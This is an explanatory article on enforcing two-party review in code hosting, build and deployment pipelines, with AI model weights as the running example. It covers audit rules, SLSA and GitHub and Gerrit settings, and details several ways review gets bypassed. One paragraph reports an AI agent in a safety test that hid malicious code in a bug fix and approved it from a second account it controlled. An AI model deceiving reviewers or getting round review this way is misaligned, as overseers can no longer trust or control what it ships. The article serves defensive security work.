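# Enforcing two-party review in build and deployment pipelines

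## What two-party review is and where it can be enforced

Two-party review is a rule that a change to software takes effect only after someone other than its author has approved it. Most engineers know it as code review, where a colleague reads a proposed change to the source code before it joins the official copy. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in Google's book on secure and reliable systems, classes mandatory code review as a form of multi-party authorization, meaning that no individual can submit a change alone. But code passes through several systems before it runs, and requiring approval for source code changes does little if someone can put a program directly on the machines that run it.

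### The path of one changed line

Suppose an AI developer runs an internal service that loads model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, from storage onto the machines that answer users. The service also keeps backup copies of the weights. An engineer changes one line of the service's code, which sets where those copies go.

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it on outside hardware, beyond the developer's monitoring. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave this as a reason for the security measures it described in May 2025. An Anthropic employee who wants access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's authorization, and the access expires after a limited time. A service that loads weights all day can't wait for a colleague's approval each time, so it has standing access. Anyone who controls the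 service's code can therefore reach the weights without making a request. Requiring a second person's authorization for employee access protects little unless changes to that code also need a second person's approval.

The engineer edits the file and saves the edit in a version control system such as Git as a commit, which records the change with its author and date. Git identifies the resulting state of all the files, called a revision, by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their content and history. Changing even one character produces a different revision with a different hash.

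The commit starts on a branch, a named line of development that moves forward as commits are added. The official code is on another branch, usually main, on a code host such as GitHub. To get the commit into main, the engineer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of commits into a branch, where reviews and test results are collected. Main is a protected branch, so the code host updates it only when stated conditions are met, such as a colleague's approval. The conditions may include approval by a code owner, a person or team whose approval the host requires for changes to named files. A bypass list may exempt certain people, teams or apps from the rule.

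The pull request starts the continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, which automatically tests, builds and deploys software. A workflow, usually a file in the same repository, defines which steps the pipeline runs, which events trigger them and which credentials they use. The tests pass, a colleague approves, and the host merges the change into main.

The next step is the build, which turns source code into an artifact, the thing a machine runs, such as a binary, a package or a container image (a program packed with the files it needs). A careful builder also signs build provenance, a statement of which source, dependencies and parameters produced the artifact. Provenance is one kind of attestation, a signed statement about a revision or an artifact. Another attestation might record that two people agreed to a revision.

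Deployment assigns the artifact to an environment, here the production machines. The system that starts software can run a deploy-time check and refuse any artifact or setting that breaks policy, as Google's internal system does. The changed line takes effect only once the program is running. The program runs under a service identity, which is a set of credentials that belongs to the program and not to a person, and uses those credentials to reach the stored weights.

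### Threats inside and outside its reach

An engineer who submits a change may want to steal the model weights, a thief may have taken over the engineer's account, or the engineer may have pasted in the address of a test server by mistake. In all three cases, the code host receives a change from an authenticated account, so Google describes its controls as limits on what one employee can do alone, whatever the intent.

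A required approval helps with all of these, though not equally. Spradlin and colleagues expect review and automated testing to significantly reduce the risk from mistakes. For deliberate backdoors, they claim only that review makes the attack harder and more likely to be detected, because the attacker has to write something that a colleague will accept. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between its authors and its users, describes an attack that a second reader could have caught. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor.

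Two people acting together can defeat two-party review, and so can an outsider who has stolen two accounts. A company can require more reviewers, or more senior ones, but SLSA warns of diminishing returns. An approval also doesn't guarantee that the reviewer understood the change. The current SLSA version, 1.2, lists flaws disguised as harmless code and reviewers who approve without reading as threats it does not address. An older version cited an experiment in which a researcher tried to slip vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, and two-party review caught most but not all of them.

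One person or AI agent can control two accounts. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing AI agents with live internet access when one of them opened a pull request on an open-source project, with malicious code hidden inside a genuine bug fix. The agent then used a second account it controlled to fake approval, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). SLSA's *Source* requirements exclude this by counting only trusted persons, meaning humans whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. Others may comment but can't approve. An employee who also controls a robot account with review rights is harder to exclude, and SLSA calls this a common way around two-party review. SLSA suggests barring robots from contributing and reviewing, or requiring more human reviews where they take part.

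### The full property

Carried through to the running service, two-party review means that no one person can make unapproved code or settings take effect. That requires four conditions at once:

1. Someone other than the author approved every change in the source history, on the exact revision that merged.
2. A builder that no one person can alter made the artifact from that source.
3. The run-time settings went through the same review.
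4. People can change the rules and gates only under the same rule.

Approval must apply to the exact revision because an engineer could otherwise get a harmless line approved and then replace it before the merge. SLSA therefore applies the requirement to the final revision, so edits made during review need review too. An earlier edition of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* says that cancelling approvals after each edit adds substantial friction, and that some producers may prefer to accept the risk. For weights, avoiding that friction does not seem worth the risk.

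Reviewing "every change" also means covering each revision that enters main's history. A pull request can contain one commit that adds something harmful and another that removes it. The reviewer then sees no net difference, but the harmful revision still enters the history. SLSA's remedy is to let each review produce at most one new commit, or else to put every commit through the full process. Under SLSA, an organization vouches only for revisions made after it turned the control on, and if the control lapses, the organization must start again from a new revision.

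Even if every change in a repository was reviewed, a deployed artifact may have been built from other code. Engineers who build on their own workstations can include unreviewed edits by accident. Someone could also point the official builder at an unprotected branch or pass it an unexpected parameter; Spradlin and colleagues note that a single compiler option can completely change a program's behavior. They recommend splitting the builder into a trusted part that sets up the build and signs the provenance, and a separate environment that runs the project's own build commands without access to the signing key. The deploy-time check can then compare the repository, branch and parameters recorded in the provenance with the expected values. Administrators of the build machines remain a concern. SLSA gives the example of an on-call engineer whose debugging access is enough to alter a build in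 progress.

Settings get less scrutiny than code. If the destination of the backup copies is a start-up option rather than a line in a file, an engineer can change it without touching the source. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never build a production program from a locally modified copy may deploy an unreviewed configuration change without hesitation. At Google, the options supplied at deployment go through the same review as code by default. The equivalent at an AI developer includes the serving configuration, the prompts, flags, routing rules and parameters that determine how a deployed model behaves. Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that some settings will be hard to review this way.

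Administrators who can switch the rules off can also bypass review. SLSA describes an administrator who removes a branch's protection, pushes a change and then restores the protection to hide what happened. The earlier SLSA text said that administrators must be subject to the same controls as everyone else, and that changes to the controls should have their own review process. Version 1.2 calls for measures to "prevent and detect" abuse, with two-person approvals and audit logging as examples. Logging alone would leave the administrator free to act, so the older wording is the better definition. Google follows it for its deployment policies, where changing a policy is a code change and needs review.

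During an outage, the reviewed route may be too slow, so Spradlin and colleagues recommend a "breakglass" procedure that bypasses the deployment policy, provided that every use raises an alarm and uses stay rare. Google's version requires a written justification and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. This is a sensible compromise, but it is still an exception to two-party review, because one person can start unreviewed code.

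### Counting the identities that suffice

A company can measure how far it is from the full property by counting the identities that can each get an unapproved change running on their own. An identity is a person's account or a token that a program uses to log in. The full property requires a count of zero. The figures below are invented.

A company has 200 engineers, each of whom can merge into main alone. It introduces a branch rule that requires one approval but leaves 12 administrators on the bypass list. Automated jobs that used to run under engineers' accounts get 5 tokens of their own, which the company also exempts from the rule so that the jobs don't stall. The number of people and tokens that can merge without approval falls from 200 to 17.

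The count of 17 covers only merging. Suppose that 6 people can log in to the build machines, 4 of whom are among the 12 administrators already counted, and that 20 on-call engineers can start any artifact in production, 5 of whom are also in the 17. Adding the 2 people and 15 engineers not yet counted gives 17 + 2 + 15 = 34 for the whole path. A deploy-time check that accepts only artifacts built from main would remove those 15 engineers, lowering the count to 19, unless they can also use the emergency bypass.

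People can get hold of tokens. If 30 engineers with no exemption of their own can read one of the 5 tokens, those 30 can act alone again, whatever the branch rule requires of their own accounts. SLSA allows an organization to permanently exempt a trusted robot from review, on the understanding that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. The threat list in the same version recommends two-party review even for changes that robots write. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the exemption is harmless only where that understanding is correct. This matters more as companies adopt coding agents, which are AI systems that use tools to write, test, review or merge code, often under a token or an employee's account.

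The number of accounts is a crude measure of safety, because a thief needs only one and administrators' accounts are the most worth stealing. Having 17 accounts instead of 200 therefore does not make a company twelve times safer, but the company can watch them far more closely and use the list to choose which exemption to remove next.

### Policy, record and enforcement

A company can require review of all code, see nearly everyone comply, and still have a count of 200. A policy is a rule that people should get a review. A record, such as an approval on a pull request or a signed attestation, shows that a review happened. Enforcement means that a machine blocks the change when the approval is missing. With only a policy, the service will run the engineer's line even if it goes in unreviewed, perhaps without anyone noticing. Records let an investigator find the missing approval later, but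 only enforcement keeps the line from running.

Google's system blocks non-compliant jobs at deployment. At least once a day, another process looks for running jobs that no longer meet their policy and alerts the owners. A day's delay is tolerable for many services, but a service that can copy model weights may have already sent a copy out by the time the owners get the alert.

Enforcement also needs records, because a deploy-time check can't distinguish a reviewed artifact from an unreviewed one without trustworthy evidence of where the artifact came from. SLSA advises against inferring this from a platform's configuration, which is almost impossible to get right and keep right. Spradlin and colleagues note that companies often let deployments through when the checking service is down, to keep their products available, and a log is then the only way to find out which deployments weren't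 checked.

It is hard to tell from outside a company which of these is in place. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report states that humans review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, including some research code and the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure. This describes a practice, and its coverage is incomplete. Anthropic's May 2025 account is closer to describing enforcement. It includes mandatory signed commits and designated owners for critical files in the company's most sensitive repositories, but it also lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" as remaining work. According to ai.rud.is, the company's ten listed controls still included two-party approval for access to weights as of August 2026, but they still did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines such insiders as people who have persistent access,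 or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. This would probably include an engineer who maintains a service that reads weights.

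## Audit rules for software changes, from 2002

Companies kept programmers away from production machines long before code hosts could block unapproved merges. The idea came from bookkeeping. A clerk who can both authorize and record a payment can steal money and hide the theft, so firms give those duties to different people. Similarly, a programmer who maintains the payroll program and can also install new versions of it could change a few lines to raise one salary and leave the increase out of the printed totals.

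The version control systems of the early 2000s recorded who had changed a file, but they had no pull requests and rarely required approval. Companies therefore separated development from deployment by letting only an operations team log in to the production machines. After finishing a change, a developer filled in a request, a manager signed it, and the operations team installed the new version.

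Separating writing from releasing falls short of two-party review. The operator who installs a program checks that someone signed the request, but nobody has to read the code. An operator who can also edit the source could write a change and install it alone. The separation still reduces the number of identities that can each get an unapproved change running from the number of developers to the number of operators, which is usually a large drop.

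### Sarbanes-Oxley and program changes

In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to what the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) later called "spectacular audit failures and corporate malfeasance". The Act created the PCAOB, which writes standards for the auditors of listed companies. Section 404 requires a company's management to report every year on whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. At most larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

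Auditing standards, mainly the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, adopted in 2007, bring program changes into the audit. Section 404 itself does not mention software. Suppose a bank's program calculates the interest on every loan. If an auditor checks the calculation in March, the check supports the December accounts only if nobody has altered the program in between. The auditor therefore also needs evidence about IT general controls, which include controls over program changes and access to programs. An appendix to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, a predecessor of the current rules on assessing risk, lists unauthorized program changes among the risks an auditor must understand. It also lists IT staff gaining more access than their duties require, "thereby breaking down segregation of duties".

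These rules have force because neither management nor the auditor can call a company's controls effective if there is even one material weakness. A material weakness is a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. AS 2201 does not explicitly require a second person to approve code changes, but companies adopted approvals because they are convenient evidence to show an auditor.

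The rules also cover only some of a company's software. The SEC (2007), the US securities regulator, told managers they need to evaluate only the IT general controls that their financial reporting controls depend on. The weight-loading service from the earlier example doesn't calculate anything in the accounts, so a Sarbanes-Oxley audit would probably leave it out. However, the PCAOB's definition of internal control also covers unauthorized use of assets if that use could materially affect the financial statements.

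### What SOC 2 and NIST ask for

Many software companies first encounter change controls through SOC 2, a report companies commission from an accounting firm to show customers how they protect their data. No law requires the report, but large customers often do. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria. Criterion CC8.1 is that "the entity authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures to meet its objectives.

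The criterion makes the company as a whole responsible for all those actions and does not say how many people must take part. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, notes that CC8.1 does not require two-person review, and that the startup in the study chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence. The company states which controls it uses to meet the criterion, and the auditor tests those. One company may promise that a non-author approves every change, while another promises only that a manager signs off on each release. Both can receive a clean report, so a customer who cares about the difference has to read the description of the controls.

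The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more specific guidance in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from which organizations choose. A companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, assigns some of these controls to low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a system's failure could do. Federal agencies must start from the baseline that fits each system and document their reasons for removing any control. For most other organizations, the catalogue is voluntary unless a contract requires it. Five of its entries concern who may change software.

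| Control | What it asks for | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, configuration change control | Review proposed changes, approve or reject them, and keep records | Moderate and high |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Define and enforce limits on who can change the system | Low, moderate and high |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that need different people, and set access to match | Moderate and high |
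| CM-5(4), dual authorization for changes | Require two people for changes to components the organization selects | None |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization for access | Require two people for privileged commands or other actions the organization selects | None |

CM-5(4) comes closest to enforced two-party review. Its guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, bars changes to selected components "unless two qualified individuals approve and implement such changes". Both people must have the skill to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it, which is more than most code review rules demand. The guidance also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

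No baseline includes either form of dual authorization, so an agency can meet even the high baseline without it. The high baseline does add a version of CM-3 in which automated tools prohibit changes until the designated approvals are received. However, the organization still decides whose approval counts, and the control does not expressly bar authors from approving their own changes. AC-5 might bar them if the organization lists writing and approving code among the duties it separates.

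The omission follows from NIST's stated assumption that the baselines do not address insider threats. An organization that faces such threats will probably need further controls from the catalogue. This includes an AI developer worried about an employee copying its weights, so meeting a NIST baseline is little evidence of whether one engineer could copy them.

NIST (2025) issued release 5.2.0 on August 27, 2025, following an executive order, to improve the security and reliability of software updates and patches. The release added three entries, on log formats, finding the root causes of flaws, and designing systems to withstand attacks. None of the five entries in the table is on the list of changes, and NIST confirmed that the baselines stayed the same. FedRAMP, the US government's authorization program for cloud services, was still using this release in 2026, according to its *Configuration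 Management* page.

### How an auditor tests changes

Suppose the company of 200 engineers from the earlier example put 10,000 changes into production during the year. Its stated control is that someone other than the author approves each change before release. To check whether the control worked, an auditor would take roughly the following steps.

The auditor starts by asking for a list of every change that reached production. The list should come from the system that deploys software, because a list of tickets would omit any change made without one. The list also limits what the auditor tests. Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to look at changes deployed to production, which would leave out merges between working branches.

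Next, the auditor checks that the list is complete. One way is to trace each version running on the production machines back to an entry. AS 2201 mentions a report of the dates on which programs in production were compiled, as evidence that a control inside them has not changed. The same report could expose a program rebuilt on a day when the list shows no change. It also helps to watch an employee run the query that produces the list, since a filter can silently drop entries. Amendments that the PCAOB adopted in 2024, set out in the Federal Register, put more weight on controls over information technology and on the reliability of electronic evidence.

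The auditor then draws a sample. The PCAOB's standard sets no sample size, but auditors should gather more evidence when the risk is higher. In practice, 25 is a common size for a control that operates every day. Under the standard, auditors should also vary the timing and extent of their tests from year to year so that staff can't predict them.

For each of the 25 changes, the auditor looks for a ticket that explains it, an approval, a test result and the name of whoever deployed it. Someone other than the author should have approved the deployed revision before it went out, and the tests should have passed on that same revision. If the company says it separates writing code from releasing it, the deployer should also be someone other than the author.

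The PCAOB ranks ways of checking a control, from least to most convincing, as asking people, observing them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. An engineer's assurance that "we always get a review" is much weaker evidence than the approval record, and the strongest test is to try to release an unapproved change and see whether the system blocks it.

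The standard provides for only reasonable assurance and allows a control to be judged effective even if some approvals are missing. The auditor has to find out why an approval is missing and may test more changes. This approach is reasonable for accounts, where a small error usually leads to a small misstatement, but poor for access to model weights, which could be stolen through a single deviation.

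Finally, the auditor checks who could have overridden the control. The company in the example had 12 administrators on its bypass list and 5 exempt tokens. The auditor asks for both lists, finds out who can read the tokens, and searches the logs for times when someone used an exemption or switched the rule off. Even if all 25 sampled changes were properly approved, those 17 identities could have merged changes without approval. AS 2201 warns that collusion and improper management override can circumvent internal control, and that safeguards can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

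### Testing a setting instead of a sample

If people enforce the approval rule by hand, the auditor needs to check many examples, because a reviewer may be less careful on some days than others. A branch rule on a code host treats every change alike until somebody alters the rule, so the auditor can read the setting, try one change with an approval and one without, and conclude that the rule handles the rest the same way.

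The PCAOB accepts this reasoning for automated controls within applications, which it says are generally not subject to breakdowns caused by human failure. It allows benchmarking, in which the auditor tests such a control once and relies on the result in later years. The auditor must verify that the control has not changed since the test, and the general controls over program changes, program access and computer operations must still be effective. The SEC likewise told managers that automated controls may be more efficient to evaluate than manual ones when the general controls work. Google later automated some of its Sarbanes-Oxley checks at deployment.

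This reasoning is circular when the automated control is itself the rule on program changes. The auditor wants to rely on the branch rule because nobody has changed it, but an administrator may be able to switch it off and on again, as in SLSA's example. A screenshot taken on December 31 wouldn't show that the rule was off in June. To rely on the setting for the whole year, the auditor needs a log of changes to it, preferably one that the administrators can't edit.

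The rule may also depend on other data. The PCAOB gives the example of an interest calculation whose accuracy depends on a table of rates. Similarly, a branch rule depends on the bypass list and the file that names code owners, so an auditor who checks only that the "require approval" box is ticked has tested just part of the control.

### What a sample of 25 can find

Suppose that 100 of the company's 10,000 changes, or 1%, went out without approval. A change picked at random has a 99% chance of being an approved one. The chance that all 25 sampled changes are approved is 0.99 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 78%. The sample therefore finds at least one unapproved change with probability 1 − 0.99^25, which is about 22%. (The formula treats each draw as independent. An auditor would not pick the same change twice, but in a population this large the correction is negligible.)

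If only one of the 10,000 changes is malicious, the chance that a sample of 25 includes it is 25 divided by 10,000, or 0.25%. For other sample sizes, the chance is the sample size divided by 10,000.

| Changes sampled | Chance of finding an unapproved change if 1,000 exist | If 100 exist | If 1 exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 22% | 0.25% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 3% |

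An auditor who samples 25 changes will usually catch a company that breaks its own rule a tenth of the time, but will usually miss one that breaks it once in a hundred changes. The sample will almost never include one particular change. The auditor would need to examine 5,000 changes to have an even chance of including it.

If 11% of changes lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would still contain only approved changes about one time in twenty. After a clean result, an auditor who wants 95% confidence can therefore conclude only that the unapproved share is below roughly 11%, which in this company could mean more than 1,000 changes. The auditor also can't rely on the absence of detected misstatements, because the PCAOB says that this does not show that a control is effective.

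The chance of catching an attack is lower than 0.25%, which is only the chance that the malicious change lands in the sample. The auditor checks that a review took place and seldom judges the code, so they will notice the change only if its paperwork is faulty. An attacker who persuaded a colleague to approve the change, or approved it from a second account, leaves the same records as everyone else. By the time of the audit, the change may also have been running for months.

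Audits therefore test whether a company routinely follows its review process, and seldom catch an individual attack. They still help somewhat against attackers, because an employee who knows that the company routinely skips review can sneak in a change more easily than one whose change would be the only one to skip it. But a clean audit report is weak evidence that nobody has slipped a change past review.

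When the records are electronic, a company can use a script to check all 10,000 changes for a valid approval on the right revision instead of sampling them. Manji estimates that such a check on 786 merged pull requests takes roughly a thousand read-only queries, few enough to run on a schedule. If the list is complete and the records are accurate, the script finds a lone unapproved change every time instead of once in 400 audits. It cannot detect careless or fraudulent approvals, and it finds unapproved changes only after they have gone in.

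### Emergency changes

A payment system that fails at night may need a fix before a second engineer is available to review it. Auditors generally accept releasing the fix without prior review, provided the company planned for such emergencies. The usual procedure defines what counts as an emergency, lets the on-call engineer release the fix, and records who released it and why. A second person then reviews the change within a set time, often the next working day, and the company runs any tests the engineer skipped.

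CC8.1 provides for emergency changes, and Manji expects an auditor to treat approval after the fact under a recorded emergency procedure as a different finding from no approval. An auditor would want timestamps showing that the company declared the emergency before the release, since someone could add an emergency label later to cover any change that missed its review. The share of changes with that label is also worth checking, because a company that releases 2,000 of its 10,000 changes as emergencies is using the procedure routinely.

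In the PCAOB's terms, approval before release is a preventive control and approval afterwards is a detective one. Effective control of financial reporting often combines the two, which is sensible because errors in the accounts can be corrected. If a bad fix miscalculates interest and a reviewer notices the next day, the company can correct the figures before it publishes them. A theft of model weights can't be undone, so a company that takes its emergency procedure from its Sarbanes-Oxley controls should probably not extend it unchanged to services that can read weights. At a minimum, an emergency bypass for such a service needs to alert a security team immediately, as Google's does.

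### Teams too small to separate duties

A startup with three engineers can't keep a separate team to release software. The PCAOB recognizes that a small company may have too few people to segregate duties, and tells auditors to evaluate the company's alternative controls. To make up for a deficiency, a compensating control must be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. A manager's trust in the engineers would not qualify. NIST also notes that small businesses may lack the structure its baselines assume, and lets organizations select compensating controls.

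Two engineers are enough for two-party review, even if both also deploy. Each can approve the other's changes, and the code host can require that approval. This is cheaper than the old separation between developers and operators, and arguably better, because the second person has to look at the change. The administrator account is harder to control, since in a small team it usually belongs to one of the same engineers. The company can give that account to a founder who doesn't write code, or have the system report every use of it to someone who can't delete the report.

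A company with only one engineer needs a substitute for the second reviewer. The deployment system can notify a manager of each release, and the manager can compare the notices with the work the company requested. An outside contractor can review changes to the most sensitive code. The company can also buy standard software whose source it cannot modify, so that there are fewer programs anyone can alter. For financial systems, someone outside engineering can reconcile the program's output with bank statements. This can catch a false figure regardless of who caused it, but it cannot detect that someone has copied a file of model weights.

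## Required approvals on code hosting platforms, from 2008

The approvals that auditors sampled in the early 2000s were usually recorded in a ticketing system, and anyone with access to production could change it without approval. Code hosts later put the approval and the official branch in the same system, so the server could block updates to the branch until they were approved. GitHub introduced pull requests in 2008, did not let projects require approval until 2016, and was still closing gaps in 2026.

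### From a message to a condition

Google already required internal review of any change to code or configuration files, with a few exceptions that were reviewed after deployment, according to Linux Today's *Gerrit*, a report on an October 2009 talk by the engineer Shawn Pearce. When Google released Android as open source, its engineers wanted a review tool for Git like Mondrian, which the company used internally. They began by patching another review tool, Rietveld, and soon had a separate program, Gerrit, according to its published history. HTC, Qualcomm and Sony Ericsson were using Gerrit by the time of Pearce's talk.

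Developers send a proposed change to Gerrit, where reviewers vote on it. Gerrit adds the change to the branch only if it satisfies a submit rule. Gerrit's *Prolog Submit Rules Cookbook* explains how administrators can write such rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. By December 2021 they could use simpler conditions. In an example from Gerrit's *Submit Requirements* (2021), a change needs a +2 vote for code review before anyone can submit it.

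GitHub launched without code review. Its first pull requests, announced on February 23, 2008, were messages with a link to a modified copy of a repository, as Cipriani recounts in *The Pull Request* (2024). On September 3, 2015, in *Protected branches and required status checks*, GitHub announced that administrators could stop people from overwriting a branch's history with a "force push" and could block merges until automated tests passed. On September 14, 2016, GitHub (2016) first let administrators require human review, with at least one approval and no reviewer still asking for changes. GitHub added code owners on July 6, 2017, and *Introducing code owners* (2017) credits the idea to the OWNERS files of the Chromium browser project.

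A branch can require a pull request but no review. GitHub separated the two settings in November 2021 for teams that wanted pull requests only for tracking or testing, as it explained in *Require pull requests without requiring reviews*. An auditor who sees that the main branch requires pull requests therefore also has to check whether it requires any approvals, and how many.

GitHub released rulesets to all its users on July 24, 2023 (*Repository rules are generally available*, 2023). A ruleset is a named list of rules for branches or tags, and on some plans it can cover many repositories. Rulesets work alongside the older branch protection rules. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, the platform combines every rule that applies to a branch and enforces the strictest version of each, so adding a weak ruleset cannot loosen a strong one.

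GitLab, a rival host, calls pull requests "merge requests". It also uses code owners in its approval rules (tenthirtyam, *CODEOWNERS automating code review ownership*, 2026).

### How a host decides whether a pull request may merge

Suppose Ana opens a pull request that changes the line setting where the weight-loading service sends its backup copies. The branch rule requires one approval, and Ben is the reviewer.

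To discount an author's own approval, a host has to identify the author. The author's name on a Git commit isn't reliable, because anyone can type any name there. Hosts therefore use the logged-in account, but they differ on which account matters. GitHub doesn't let the account that opened a pull request approve it. Gerrit's developers rejected the equivalent approach when they added a setting against self-approval. In *Add config and rule to ignore self approval on labels*, they pointed out that anyone could then upload a new version of a colleague's change and approve it. They also rejected using the name on the commit, because an engineer could copy a colleague's old patch into a new change and approve it. They settled on barring whoever uploaded the latest version.

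Even this protection depends on configuration. After upgrading Gerrit from version 2.14 to 3.7.1, Panda reported in *Gerrit 3.7.x Submit Requirements* (2023) that people could now approve and merge their own changes. Requiring the deciding vote to come from someone other than the uploader fixed the problem.

The host then checks whether each approval counts. On GitHub, anyone with access to a repository can approve a pull request. Only approvals from people with write permission, or from a designated code owner, satisfy the rule, so an outside contributor can't get a change merged just by asking a friend to approve it.

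An approval also has to apply to a specific set of changes. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the host records the state of the diff when Ben approves. The diff is the set of lines that Ana's branch changes, measured from the last commit it shares with main. The revision that enters main can have a different hash from the one Ben read, because the host may combine Ana's lines with changes colleagues have since merged. Treating the approved diff as "the exact revision" is reasonable, since two people have seen every part of the result. However, nobody has reviewed the combination, and two changes that are harmless separately can interact badly.

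Required status checks, usually automated tests, can catch some of those interactions. Under GitHub's "strict" setting, Ana must bring her branch up to date with main before merging, so that the tests run on the combined code. The "loose" setting doesn't require this. A check satisfies the rule if its result is successful, neutral or skipped, so a test that never ran can count as a pass. Any person or program with write permission can report a result for any check, so Ana could mark her own failing test as passed unless the administrator specifies which app's results count.

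Finally, the host checks for objections and exemptions. If a reviewer has requested changes, the merge is blocked until they approve or someone dismisses their review. If Ana's account is exempt from the rule, the merge can go ahead regardless of Ben's review.

### Approved at revision A, merged at revision B

By default, an approval on GitHub remains valid after later pushes. In this example, revision A sends the backup copies to the company's own storage, and revision B sends them to an outside address. The table shows what happens to Ana's pull request under two configurations.

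| Event | One approval required | One approval required, stale approvals dismissed, latest push approved by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens the pull request at revision A | GitHub blocks the merge | GitHub blocks the merge |
| Ben approves revision A | Ana may merge | Ana may merge |
| Ana pushes revision B | Ben's approval still counts | GitHub dismisses Ben's approval |
| The tests pass on revision B | Ana may merge | GitHub still blocks the merge |
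| Ana tries to merge | Revision B enters main, and only Ana has read it | GitHub refuses until Ben or another colleague approves revision B |

Under the first configuration, the pull request shows Ben's approval and a successful merge. An audit script would detect the problem only if it compared the approved revision with the merged one. The company with 200 engineers thought its branch rule left 17 people and tokens able to merge unapproved code. Under this configuration, the number is still at least 200, because every engineer can do what Ana did.

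Requiring approval before a merge fails when the code can change after it is approved. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, warns of this "just-in-time attack" in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* and recommends the setting that dismisses stale approvals.

Dismissing stale approvals takes up reviewers' time, because on a busy branch a colleague's merge or an update from main can change the diff and cancel an approval. GitHub suggests that teams with complex pull requests instead require only a fresh approval of the latest push. Older approvals then remain valid, so if the rule requires two approvals, one of them may be for an outdated version. GitHub calls dismissal the safer choice for anyone worried about a hijacked pull request. A merge queue tests approved changes together and merges them in order. Authors then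 don't have to keep updating their branches, so a team can have strict tests with fewer repeat approvals.

Before June 2023, even careful settings left gaps. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) lists three that the company was closing:

- A user could create the merge commit on their own computer, include unreviewed changes and push it to the protected branch. GitHub now rejects such a commit unless its contents match the merge that GitHub would have made.
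- An approval could survive a change in the merge base, the commit from which GitHub measures the diff. GitHub now dismisses approvals if the new base introduces changes.
- GitHub added up approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit, so a branch could accept code although no single pull request had enough approvals. Each approval now counts only where the reviewer gave it.

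The first two repairs work only if an administrator has turned on dismissal of stale approvals or approval of the latest push. Turning on required reviews does not enable either setting.

### Reviewers who also write, and people with two accounts

Suppose Ben finds a mistake in Ana's pull request, pushes a correction to her branch and then approves the result. GitHub bars Ana from approving the pull request because she opened it, but Ben's approval counts even though nobody else has read his correction. Dismissing stale approvals doesn't help, because Ben can approve again after pushing.

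GitHub added a rule for this case that requires approval of the most recent push, as Houwing explains in *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy*. Someone other than Ben must approve the final version. Ana can't, because she opened the pull request, so they need a third person. A team of two can avoid needing a third if Ben describes the correction in a comment and Ana makes it herself.

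The setting checks only who pushed last. If Ben pushes a correction and Ana then tidies it up with another push, Ben is again free to approve, even though nobody else may have reviewed his earlier lines. Requiring two approvals and dismissing stale ones closes this gap because a second reviewer must then approve the final version. It also doubles the reviewing work, so a company might reserve it for code that can access model weights.

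None of these settings helps if Ana controls two accounts, because a code host can't reliably detect that both belong to her. The company has to check this itself by tying each account with write permission to one employee in its staff directory. This includes accounts used by robots and coding agents, which may be able to approve their own or their operators' changes.

Administrators sometimes have a legitimate second account for ordinary work. Gerrit's designers tried to make this unnecessary. According to Gerrit's *Access control*, administrators do not automatically get the right to approve or submit code, so they can use the same account for administration and ordinary work. They could presumably still grant themselves those rights, but a log can record that extra step.

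### Branches, tags and code-owner files

A branch rule protects only the branches whose names it matches. If a rule covers only main but the deployment pipeline also builds from release branches, an engineer may be able to put unreviewed code on one of them. Administrators can write a pattern that covers several branches, but patterns are easy to get wrong. In *Creating rulesets for a repository*, GitHub warns that a single asterisk doesn't match a slash. A rule for "release/*" would therefore protect release/december but not release/2026/december.

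Many pipelines build from tags instead. A tag is a name for one revision, such as v2.4. People tend to treat tags as permanent, but Git allows them to be moved, so v2.4 may refer to reviewed code on Monday and different code on Tuesday. Administrators need a separate tag ruleset to prevent this. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists rules that restrict who can create, update or delete matching tags. Blocking updates is not enough if an engineer can delete the tag and recreate it at another revision. Deploying by hash, and only from revisions on main, would be safer still.

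Code owners narrow the choice of reviewer. A company might list its security team as the owner of the weight-loading service, so that Ana can't rely on approval from a colleague who knows nothing about weights. The list is a file in the repository called CODEOWNERS, and anyone with write permission can propose a change to it. GitHub applies the version on the branch that will receive the change, so Ana still needs the security team's approval if she removes the team from the list and changes the service in the same pull request. But if CODEOWNERS itself has no owner, she can remove the team in one pull request, with any colleague's approval, and change the service in the next.

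In *About code owners*, GitHub advises naming an owner for the CODEOWNERS file itself. GitHub says the most secure method is to keep the file in the .github directory and name an owner for either the file or the whole directory. Naming an owner for the whole directory also protects the GitHub Actions workflows stored there.

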